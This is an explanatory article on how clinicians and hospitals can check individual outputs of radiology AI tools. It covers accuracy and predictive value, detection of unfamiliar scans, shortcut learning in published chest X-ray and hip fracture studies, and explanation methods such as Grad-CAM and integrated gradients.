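# Checking single outputs of diagnostic deep learning tools: explanations, adversarial inputs and performance drift

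## What a diagnostic tool outputs, and what it takes to check one output

Diagnostic deep learning tools are computer programs that take in a medical scan and return a finding about the patient. Some detect bleeding on a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head, some mark nodules in the lungs, and some outline tumours. Developers build these tools by fitting a large mathematical function, a neural network, to thousands of scans with known diagnoses, rather than by writing rules for recognising a bleed. The output for one patient's scan can be a score, a yes/no finding, an outlined region or a text. A clinician, most often a radiologist, then has to decide whether to believe that output.

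Hospitals already use these tools widely. In the UK, 75% of radiology departments reported using AI in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026 with responses from every department. The figure was 69% in 2024, according to the College's announcement, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. Image interpretation is the most common use, at 58% of departments, and 26% use AI to move urgent scans up the queue. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and apparently none of them uses generative AI. Radiology accounted for about 76% of the total in December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of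 Clinical AI* (2026). But authorisation is a poor measure of use, and the same brief describes clinical adoption as slow. The UK survey is a better guide, although it counts departments rather than scans.

### From scan to score to finding

A computer stores a scan as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The convolutional neural network is the most established kind of network for images. In *Convolutional neural networks*, Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists how it turns that grid into a score.

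The network slides a much smaller grid of numbers, a kernel, across the image. A typical kernel is 3 × 3. At each position the network multiplies the nine kernel values by the nine pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, a feature map, which has high values wherever the image resembles the kernel's pattern (a horizontal edge, for instance). A simple function then sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. The next layer applies its own kernels to these maps. Because each layer works on the results of the one before, the patterns grow larger and more complex from layer to layer. The last layers combine all the features into one weighted sum, $z$, and for a yes/no question a sigmoid function squeezes that sum into the range from 0 to 1:

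$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Where the tool has to choose among several diagnoses, a softmax function does the same job and makes the scores add up to 1.

The kernels and weights come from training. The network scores scans that carry a label, such as "bleed" or "no bleed", and a loss function measures the gap between score and label. An algorithm called gradient descent then slightly adjusts every kernel value and weight to reduce the loss, and the cycle repeats. Because the output depends on these learned values, which can number in the millions, a clinician can't find the reason for it by reading the program. Training also keeps any pattern that lowers the loss, whether or not the pattern is related to the disease.

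The sigmoid keeps the score between 0 and 1, but this doesn't make the score an accurate probability. To find out whether 80% of scans with a score of 0.8 contain a bleed, someone has to measure the tool's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies.

A threshold turns the score into a finding. If the threshold is 0.5, the tool reports a bleed whether a scan scores 0.51 or 0.99, and many users never see the score. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, worked with an FDA-cleared bleed detector that returns a yes/no label and the slices it marks as suspicious. The vendor doesn't disclose the detector's design or training data.

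### Measures of accuracy

Developers run a tool on a test set, a collection of scans kept out of training, to find out how often it is right. Yamashita and colleagues recommend using the test set only once, at the very end, because every round of tuning against a set of scans leaks information about those scans into the model.

Grading the outputs also requires a reference standard, the diagnosis that the graders accept as true. For some diseases, biopsy or later follow-up can provide it. For bleeding in the head, it usually comes from other readers of the same scan. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) used the original radiology report together with a second reading by a radiologist with seven years' experience. The measured accuracy is therefore the tool's agreement with those readers. If the tool caught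 a faint bleed that both readers missed, it would be counted as a false alarm.

Fang and colleagues ran the FDA-cleared detector on 2,919 head CTs, of which 1,315 showed a bleed and 1,604 did not. Their published counts work out to 783 bleeds flagged, 532 bleeds missed, 60 false alarms and 1,544 scans without a bleed left unflagged. Four standard measures can be calculated from these numbers.

| Measure | What it answers | In this sample |
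|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the patients with a bleed, what share does the tool flag? | 783 / 1,315 = 60% |
| Specificity | Of the patients without a bleed, what share does it leave unflagged? | 1,544 / 1,604 = 96% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the positive outputs, what share is right? | 783 / 843 = 93% |
| Negative predictive value | Of the negative outputs, what share is right? | 1,544 / 2,076 = 74% |

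A sensitivity of 60% is far below the published average. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. Case mix may explain part of the gap, since many of the detector's errors involved subtle bleeds or things that resemble blood on CT, such as calcification. A hospital that had relied on the pooled figure would have greatly overestimated the tool's sensitivity on these patients.

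Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms. Fang and colleagues also tested an open-source detector, which had higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the commercial one. We can't tell from this which network better separates bleeds from healthy scans, because lowering the commercial tool's threshold would also have raised its sensitivity and reduced its specificity.

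The usual way to summarize performance without choosing a single threshold is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC is useful for comparing networks but less useful for checking a single output, because it does not reflect the threshold in use or how common the disease is.

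### Why good average accuracy does not settle one case

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. A clinician reading an output doesn't yet know whether the patient has the disease, so the relevant measure is predictive value, the probability that the output is correct. Predictive value depends heavily on prevalence, the share of scanned patients who have the disease.

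A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is realistic. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), another meta-analysis, puts commercial bleed detectors at 89.9% sensitivity and 95.1% specificity. Here are the results a 90%/90% tool would give among 1,000 patients at three prevalences.

| Prevalence | Bleeds flagged | Bleeds missed | False alarms | Healthy, unflagged | Positive output is right | Negative output is right |
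|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 270 | 30 | 70 | 630 | 79% | 95% |
| 15% | 135 | 15 | 85 | 765 | 61% | 98% |
| 5% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 855 | 32% | 99% |

In general, with prevalence $p$:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\times p}{\text{sensitivity}\times p + (1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p)}$$

The tool and the threshold are the same in every row. At 5% prevalence, the tool wrongly flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients and correctly flags 45 of the 50 who have the disease, so about two in three positive outputs are wrong.

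Fang and colleagues picked these three prevalences to resemble the settings in their own institution. Among 8,935 scans from July to November 2024, bleeds appeared in 34.77% of inpatients, 9.09% of outpatients and 6.52% of emergency patients. For the imaginary 90/90 tool, a positive output would be right 83% of the time on the wards and 39% of the time in the emergency department of the same hospital. (This assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay put between settings. They may not, since different departments see different kinds of bleeds.)

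Predictive values in published studies also depend on how common the condition was in the sample. The FDA-cleared detector had a positive predictive value of 93% in a sample where 45% of the patients had a bleed. At 5% prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity give 46%. Samples closer to routine practice avoid this distortion. The 2,960 scans that Tombach and colleagues used had a prevalence of 10.5%. In *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026) compared a commercial detector with a first-year radiology resident on consecutive emergency scans taken on one scanner over three months.

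For a single patient, prevalence is only a starting point, because the clinician usually knows more than which department sent the scan. Odds make it easy to include that knowledge. A positive output from the 90/90 tool multiplies the odds of a bleed by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. If a clinician puts the chance of a bleed at 2% before seeing the output, the odds rise from 1:49 to 9:49, a probability of about 16%. If the patient has fallen, takes blood thinners and is drowsy, and the clinician's estimate is 40%, the same output raises it to 86%.

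Commercial detectors miss some types of bleed more often than others. In the meta-analysis of these tools, sensitivity was 94.8% for bleeding within the brain tissue, but 83.6% for subarachnoid bleeding (in the fluid-filled space around the brain) and 83.5% for subdural bleeding (under the brain's outer membrane). Each figure comes from only five or six studies, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Still, a negative output is probably weaker evidence against a subdural bleed than the overall average sensitivity suggests.

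The last problem is that an average error rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong. The 60 false alarms in the sample above had the same label as the 783 correct detections. Fang and colleagues point out that users have to spend time sorting the reliable outputs from the unreliable ones themselves. Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down for this reason. The UK census fits his account. Among departments that use AI to interpret images, 15% said it had increased their workload, 13% said it had reduced it, and nearly three quarters saw no change. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that stroke reporting had become slower: "I have to check the AI and I often conclude that it is incorrect."

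### Outputs that a clinician can and cannot check by looking

Whether an output can be checked, and how much work the check takes, depends on the kind of output. In *Explainable AI in nuclear medicine*, Holm and colleagues (2026) draw the most useful distinction, which is whether the user could perform or validate the tool's task without the tool.

A qualified reader can check an organ outline by laying it over the image. On a CT scan of the liver, the reader can see whether the outline follows the liver's edge or strays into the stomach, and can redraw it if it is wrong. The reader relies on their own eyes, and the tool's documented accuracy mainly helps them decide how closely to look.

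Looking at the scan is not enough to check a risk that a tool predicts from patterns across many organs. Holm and colleagues give the example of cachexia, a severe loss of muscle and fat in cancer patients. They hope to predict it from tissue volumes and tracer uptake throughout the body, in a project that used all three of the PET/CT tools they discuss. The model draws on similar patterns in several hundred earlier patients, more data than any one reader could take in. Because no single spot on the scan shows whether the prediction is right, a clinician can only judge it from the tool's record on past patients, any explanation that comes with the output, and evidence from outside the scan, such as the patient's weight over the past months.

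Holm and colleagues conclude that outputs of this second kind likely require an explanation, while others hold that rigorous validation is enough. Their conclusion is based on reasoning in meetings among the members of one research project. No experiment in that project has yet shown that clinicians make better decisions in such cases when they get explanations, and the cachexia tool is still in development and not yet good enough for clinical use.

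Most detection tools fall somewhere in between, and their positive findings are easier to check than their negative ones. When a bleed detector returns a positive finding with the suspicious slices, a radiologist can open those slices and look. A negative finding comes with no location, so the only way to check it by eye is to read the whole scan, which is the work the tool was supposed to support. The FDA-cleared detector missed 532 bleeds and raised 60 false alarms, so most of its errors were in the outputs that are harder to check. Checking also depends on the reader's skill. A neuroradiologist can check an outline or a marked slice, but a junior doctor at night may be much less able to, and a subtle bleed is hard for both.

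### How a validated tool can still mislead

Suppose a study found that a tool did well on a proper test set, at a sensible threshold, in patients like those it is now used on. The tool will still make ordinary errors at roughly the rate the study measured. Three other kinds of failure may not show up in the study at all.

A diagnostic tool may reach the right answer through a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease. An example is a marker that one hospital prints on its X-rays. If that hospital treats sicker patients, using the marker lowers the training loss, so the tool learns to use it. Test scans from the same hospitals contain the same marker, so the shortcut works on them too and the measured accuracy is high. But the tool can misdiagnose a sick patient whose image has no marker, or a healthy patient whose image has one.

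Someone may have altered the scan on purpose to make the model err, often in ways a human would not notice. Such a scan is called an adversarial input. Gradient descent, which trains the model, calculates how the loss changes with each weight. The same method can calculate how the score changes with each pixel, which shows which tiny alterations would push the score across the threshold. Ordinary test sets contain no adversarial inputs, so high accuracy on them is not evidence that the model resists such attacks.

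The setting may also have changed since the test. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, alter a protocol or start to receive different patients. Such changes are called data drift, and they can lead to performance drift, a change in how often the tool is right. A change in prevalence alone can reduce performance, as could happen if a tool moved from the wards to the emergency department. A department may be slow to notice because most radiological AI tools in use lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI.

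### The order of the checks

The checks on a single output have a natural order, starting with the scan. If the scan is unlike those used to train the model (an out-of-distribution input), the model's accuracy figures may not apply, and there is little point in studying the output further. If the scan is suitable, the clinician can ask for an explanation, such as a saliency map, which highlights the image regions that most influenced the output. An explanation can look convincing and still misdescribe what the model computed, so it needs to be tested before anyone relies on it. The clinician then needs a measure of confidence in this particular output, because overall accuracy doesn't provide one. The clinician's own judgement also needs a safeguard, because people tend to accept a machine's advice even when their own evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

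Tests for adversarial inputs and declining performance come later in the sequence. The department and the vendor are largely responsible for these tests, which need software or records that a single clinician at a workstation rarely has. PET and SPECT scans, which show where a radioactive tracer collects in the body, add their own difficulties to nearly all of these checks. The last step is deciding what to do about the patient and the tool when a check fails.

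## Checking that the scan is one the tool was built to read

A neural network returns a score for any grid of numbers of the right size. If a routing error sends a knee X-ray to a tool for chest X-rays, the tool may report pneumonia, because it can't reject a scan unless the developer has added a way to do so. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenMIBOOD* that models often give very confident predictions on scans unlike their training data, even when those predictions are completely wrong. The first check is therefore of the scan itself, regardless of the score.

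### Intended use, acquisition, quality and metadata

Regulators assess a medical device for the intended use its manufacturer states. A clinician has to check that the patient's age group, the body part scanned and the indication (the reason for the scan) match that statement. The indication is the easiest to overlook. A head CT taken after a fall can have the same recorded settings and body part as one taken a week after brain surgery, but the second may show blood and air left by the operation. If the developer tested the tool only on new injuries, its published sensitivity and specificity don't apply to the second patient.

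The next thing to check is the acquisition, meaning how the scanner made the image. The scanner model, slice thickness, protocol and contrast (an injected dye that looks bright on CT, as fresh blood does) all affect the pixel values. So does reconstruction, the calculation that turns a CT scanner's raw measurements into an image. A sharper reconstruction filter gives more detail but also more noise. Radiologists adjust to all these differences almost without noticing, but a network trained only on smooth images may not adjust to sharper ones.

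*RAISE*, a set of safety recommendations for radiology AI (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), proposes that software check each scan before the tool runs, using automatic checks known as input guardrails. The software would confirm the type of scan, read the body part from the file, compare the acquisition settings with the permitted limits, and measure noise, motion and foreign bodies against ranges from the vendor. Cardoso and colleagues want hospitals to run these checks on one shared platform, because building them separately for each of the nearly 700 products then on the market would cost too much. They also see a need for human review.

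| Check | What software can test | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Age and body part recorded in the file | The reason for the scan, earlier surgery or treatment |
| Acquisition | Scanner, slice thickness, contrast and reconstruction against the vendor's limits | Whether a small deviation matters for this patient |
| Image quality | Noise, motion and metal against the vendor's ranges | Whether the relevant anatomy is still readable |
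| Metadata | Missing entries, and entries that contradict each other | Whether the entries match the image and the patient |

Most of the software checks rely on metadata, the labels that the scanner and staff store in the image file, and these can be wrong. When Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered chest X-rays for *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, they found that two of their three sources had inconsistent labels for frontal and side views. They labelled 892 images by hand and trained a network to recognise frontal views from the pixels. It classified 289 of 292 test images correctly. Software can therefore catch some wrong labels by analysing the image, but only for properties it has been trained to recognise.

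### How software detects an unfamiliar scan

A scan with correct metadata and permitted settings can still be unlike anything in the training data, for example because the patient has a rare disease or an implant. Out-of-distribution detection is a family of methods for finding such scans. Most of them give each scan a single score for how unusual it is and flag it if the score exceeds a cut-off.

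One way to calculate it is to measure a distance in the network's feature space. Just before its final weighted sum, the network has reduced the scan to a list of features, often a thousand or more numbers. The developer runs a large set of accepted scans, which are scans known to suit the tool, through the network and records the average list $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. For a new scan with features $f$, the distance is

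$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)}$$

If the features vary independently, this formula measures distance in standard deviations. For example, in a network with only two features, a scan that lies 2 standard deviations from the average on one and 3 on the other has a distance of $\sqrt{2^2+3^2}$, or about 3.6.

Another option is to use reconstruction error, where software learns to compress accepted scans, or their features, into a few numbers and then rebuild the original. Because the software learns only how accepted scans vary, it loses the unfamiliar features of a new scan and rebuilds it with distortions. The difference between the original and the rebuilt version measures how unusual the scan is. *Explain and Monitor Deep Learning Models for Computer Vision using Obz AI* (Chung and Binda, 2025) describes a monitoring product that offers this method and a simpler one. In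 its lung CT example, the simpler method models 16 basic statistics of each image, such as the mean and variance of its brightness, and flags scans that fit the model poorly. Chung and Binda developed the product themselves, and they report no figures on how many outliers it catches.

Developers usually set the cut-off using accepted scans alone, because nobody can collect every kind of unsuitable scan in advance. They calculate the distance for accepted scans that weren't used to set $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, then pick the value that 95% of those distances fall below. This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, but not the share of unsuitable scans that the detector misses.

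Suppose a department sends a tool 1,000 suitable scans and 20 outliers in a month. Suppose also that the suitable scans' distances follow a bell curve and the outliers' distances follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. A detector that flags outliers by distance would have a high AUROC, about 0.92.

| Suitable scans accepted | False alarms | Outliers caught | Outliers missed | Share of flags that are right |
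|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 15 | 5 | 13% |
| 95% | 50 | 13 | 7 | 21% |
| 99% | 10 | 7 | 13 | 41% |

At the usual 95% setting, the detector misses a third of the outliers. About four in five flags are wrong because outliers are so uncommon, as with tests for a rare disease. The best setting depends on what happens after a flag. If the radiologist reads the scan without the tool, a false alarm does little harm and the 90% setting is reasonable. If each flag means calling the patient back for another scan, the department will probably want fewer flags.

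### Recent tests on medical images

How well a detector performs depends mostly on how far the outliers are from the training data. Gutbrod and colleagues built their benchmark around this distance, testing 24 detection methods on 14 datasets. One part uses a network that tells Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on one type of brain MRI. The mildest shifts are a different MRI sequence and a different scanner. "Near" outliers include brains with strokes or large tumours, as well as CT scans of the same people. "Far" outliers are MRI scans of the heart and abdomen. Far outliers are generally easier to detect, and a metadata check should stop many of them. The benchmark also showed that method rankings on everyday photographs don't carry over to medical images, so a vendor's choice of a well-known method is weak evidence that it will work on scans.

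A detector can score very well when the unsuitable images in its test are very different from the intended scans. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a two-stage input check on 50 brain MRI images and 50 unrelated images, including photographs and X-rays. The test had no brain CTs or MRI slices with artefacts, which a hospital is far more likely to send by mistake than a photograph. The paper notes this limitation and calls the benchmark preliminary.

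*Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) describes a harder test, in which the outliers showed the right body part and scan type but the wrong disease. The tool outlines lung cancers on CT, and the outliers were chest CTs from patients with COVID-19 or breast cancer. A new detector, RF-Deep, was trained on a limited number of other outliers, but none from these two sets. It had an AUROC of 0.947 on the COVID-19 scans and 0.973 on the breast cancer scans.

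A hospital that tests detectors on only one kind of outlier could easily pick the wrong detector. MD-Deep, a competing method, had an AUROC of 0.964 on the breast cancer scans but only 0.712 on the COVID-19 scans. The study also measured the error rate on one group of scans at the cut-off where the detector classifies 95% of the other group correctly. MD-Deep's error rate was about 10% with breast cancer and 96% with COVID-19, so it is nearly useless for COVID-19 scans at that cut-off. A much simpler method, which uses only the tool's highest class score, did better than MD-Deep on the COVID-19 scans but worse on the breast cancer scans.

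### Shortcuts in chest X-ray models

Even when a scan passes all of these checks, the tool can still base its output on something other than the disease. The classic evidence of such shortcuts dates from 2018 to 2020.

Zech and colleagues trained and tested networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's network. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%). A model trained on images from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia.

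The journal version, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, also gives results within each hospital, which are more informative. The same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one without it, and in the pooled set many of these pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model that recognises the hospital can rank those pairs correctly without using any information about the lungs. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without the images, gave a score of 0.861.

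Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The network relied partly on a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the X-ray to mark left or right. Covering the token would not solve the problem, because when the team divided NIH images into 49 squares, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

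To test whether models exploit this, the team built training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate but divided the cases differently between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the shortcut raised the model's score on the training hospitals to 0.899 but lowered its score in Indiana to 0.641.

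Performance fell significantly in three of the five comparisons between familiar and outside hospitals, so a new hospital doesn't always cause a measurable drop. Staying at one hospital doesn't guarantee steady performance either. Mount Sinai used different brands of portable scanner on its wards and in its emergency department, and a network could tell the two groups of images apart perfectly. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the scanner brand was a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers noticed the visible differences, which included inverted colours, only when they checked the images by hand.

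In an extreme case during the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. They then swapped the left/right markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without, leaving the lungs in both unchanged. The model's odds of disease rose by a factor of about a million in the image without COVID-19 and fell by a factor of about 280 in the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. These numbers come from a single pair of images.

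DeGrave and colleagues also explain why a test at an outside hospital can miss a shortcut. Networks can detect a patient's sex and the X-ray view from scans taken at new hospitals too. If either is also linked to the disease there, the model keeps its accuracy while relying on the wrong cue.

### The hip fracture study

Shortcuts can also come from ordinary clinical facts about the patient. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays, and it detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78 (*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, 2019). They then retested it on groups in which the patients without fractures resembled those with fractures. Matching age and sex made little difference (0.76). Matching all the patient variables, which also included body mass index, pain and recent falls, reduced the AUROC to 0.67. Matching hospital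 variables such as the scanner as well reduced it to 0.52, no better than chance.

In Badgeley and colleagues' 2018 preprint, sensitivity was 74% in both the full test set and the fully matched one, but specificity fell from 74% to 37%. A positive output therefore multiplies the odds of a fracture by about 2.9 in the full set and by about 1.2 in the matched set. This means it adds almost no information for a patient whose age, history and scanner already suggest a fracture.

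Not every fracture model fails this way. Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on another group's stronger model, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99 after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so the model could still rely on a hidden shortcut, but with performance that high it probably detects the fractures themselves. The model that failed used image features learned from everyday photographs, and those features may have captured scanners and positioning better than thin fracture lines.

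### What later work found

Some changes to training reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model that was trained to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, and that did better at outside hospitals than a standard model. Such a model can still rely on differences between scanners, because this kind of training only removes shortcuts that someone has thought of. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) reports that training on detailed annotations, rather than labels for the whole image, reduced shortcut learning and improved diagnosis, especially on outside data. Detailed annotations take much more expert time to produce.

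The problem persists. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 X-ray model on two sets of patients from the same institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. The AUROC was 0.76 on one set and 0.67 on the other. Yapıcı (2026), in *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, reviewed 73 papers on AI in orthopaedics and found that limited testing on outside data is still a common barrier. He lists traces of the scanner and the site among the hidden shortcuts in such models.

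### Why a passed check is limited evidence

Input checks measure how closely a scan resembles earlier ones, and a shortcut is part of that resemblance. An X-ray from a training hospital, with that hospital's usual marker in the corner, would look entirely typical to an out-of-distribution detector. Yet this is the image on which a model that has learned the marker will use it. A department can get better evidence by copying the approach of the hip fracture study and measuring the tool's accuracy within one scanner and one group of similar patients, where the scanner can't give the answer away. (A heat map may also point to a marker, if the map itself is reliable.)

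The tool still makes its ordinary errors on a suitable scan. Shortcuts also complicate the odds calculation, which assumes that the output adds something to what the clinician already knows. If the clinician has counted the patient's age and recent fall, and the tool has picked up traces of the same facts in the X-ray, the calculation counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a clinician who combines the patient's details with the tool's output in this way, and found an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.79 for the patient's details alone and 0.86 for a single model that handled the overlap correctly. The output helped on average in that simulation, but a clinician who treats it as fully independent evidence will tend to be too sure of the diagnosis.

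## Producing an explanation of one output

A model can base its score for an X-ray on a marker in the corner, even when the image passes every input check. Finding out whether this has happened requires tracing the score back to the parts of the image that produced it. The many methods for doing this differ in what they compute, how much computation they need, and how much access to the model they require. The access requirement often determines whether a hospital can use a method.

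In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) survey about 409 brain imaging studies. They distinguish post hoc methods, which explain a finished model from outside, from methods built into the model. They also distinguish methods that work on any model from those that need a particular model design. Post hoc methods are the most common in medical imaging. Rahman and colleagues say that one method can rarely replace another, because each has its own goals and assumptions.

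### Grad-CAM heat maps

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, is one of the most common ways to make a saliency map, or heat map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues designed it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) to work on many kinds of convolutional network without retraining. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer because these capture the most complex patterns in the image and still show roughly where each one occurs.

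The software first calculates the gradient of the score with respect to every value in these maps, which is how much the score would rise if that value rose slightly. (The score here is the weighted sum before the sigmoid or softmax.) It then averages the gradients within each map, which gives one weight per map:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y$ is the score, $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $Z$ is the number of positions in the map. Finally, the software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together position by position, and sets negative totals to zero:

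$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. At a position where their values are 4 and 1, the total is 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, so the heat map is bright there. Where the values are 1 and 5, the total is −1.0 and the heat map shows nothing.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because the regions with those totals probably belong to other categories, and because maps that kept them sometimes highlighted more than the target category. This works well for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but on a scan the map leaves out evidence against the disease. For example, if a calcified spot lowered the score for a bleed, the heat map for "bleed" won't show it.

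The map is also coarse. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that takes in an image of 224 × 224 pixels and ends with feature maps of 7 × 7. Grad-CAM on this network produces 49 numbers for 50,176 pixels, so each number covers a square of 32 × 32 pixels. If the image is a chest X-ray 35 cm wide, each square is 5 cm across, and a nodule 1 cm wide fills about 3% of it. Software then enlarges the map to the size of the image, as the mammography classifier *HMC-net* does, and usually smooths it, which makes the map look much more precise than it is.

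A developer can reduce this problem by designing the network with a larger final map. *A computer‐aided diagnosis (CAD) system based on convolutional neural networks* describes a lung cancer tool for PET/CT that was given a larger final map so that its heat maps would keep their detail. A hospital can't make this change to a finished product.

Grad-CAM takes little computation, just one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, but it needs the feature maps and gradients, which only someone with the model's weights can obtain. The map shows roughly where the evidence for a finding came from. That may be enough to tell a lung from a marker in the corner of the image, but not a nodule from the rib beside it. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) also reports that Grad-CAM sometimes highlights places that the model did not use.

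### Integrated gradients

Gradients can also be traced back to single pixels, which gives a much finer map. But a plain gradient only measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can mislead when the score has levelled off. For example, a model with one pixel as its only input might have a score that rises from 0 to 1 as the brightness goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for anything brighter. At a brightness of 2, the gradient is zero, so the map assigns the pixel no importance even though the whole score depends on it.

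Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by comparing the scan with a baseline, usually a completely black image. The software brightens the baseline step by step until it becomes the scan and records the gradient at each step. Each pixel's share of the score is its average gradient multiplied by its total change in brightness:

$$\text{share}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

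Here $x$ is the scan, $x'$ is the baseline, $F$ is the model's score, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the scan). In the one-pixel example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the change in brightness, 2, gives 1, the full rise in the score.

The shares always add up to the difference between the scan's score and the baseline's score. If a scan scores 0.80 and a black image scores 0.02, the shares of all the pixels sum to 0.78. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this sum, because the software can only approximate the integral. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference. Each step requires a gradient calculation, so the method takes more computation than Grad-CAM. Both methods require the same access to the model.

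When applied to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye, the method gave large shares to pixels clustered on a few spots that seemed to be lesions. The shares were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, which suggests that the network relied on the boundaries. Grad-CAM would have been too coarse to show this, and it would have dropped the negative shares.

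The baseline must be chosen carefully for medical images, because different baselines give different maps of the same output. The formula multiplies by each pixel's difference in brightness from the baseline, so a pixel as black as the baseline always gets a share of zero. In a pneumothorax, air escapes into the space around the lung, which looks dark on an X-ray. A model may rely heavily on this dark region, but a map made with a black baseline will show little there.

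### Hiding parts of the scan

Occlusion is a simpler method that hides part of an image and measures how the output changes. If the score drops, the hidden region mattered to the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. In one photograph of a dog with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of the correct breed, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

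This method needs no access to the model's structure, weights or gradients (*Visualizing and Understanding Contrastive Learning*, 2022), so anyone who can submit an altered image and read the new score can use it. DeGrave and colleagues did a similar experiment, but they swapped left/right markers between two X-rays instead of covering them.

This method requires many runs. A square of 32 × 32 pixels that moves 16 pixels at a time has 13 × 13 = 169 positions on a 224-pixel image. For a head CT with 30 slices, moving the square across one slice at a time takes 30 × 169 = 5,070 runs for one patient. Larger squares reduce the number of runs but give a coarser map.

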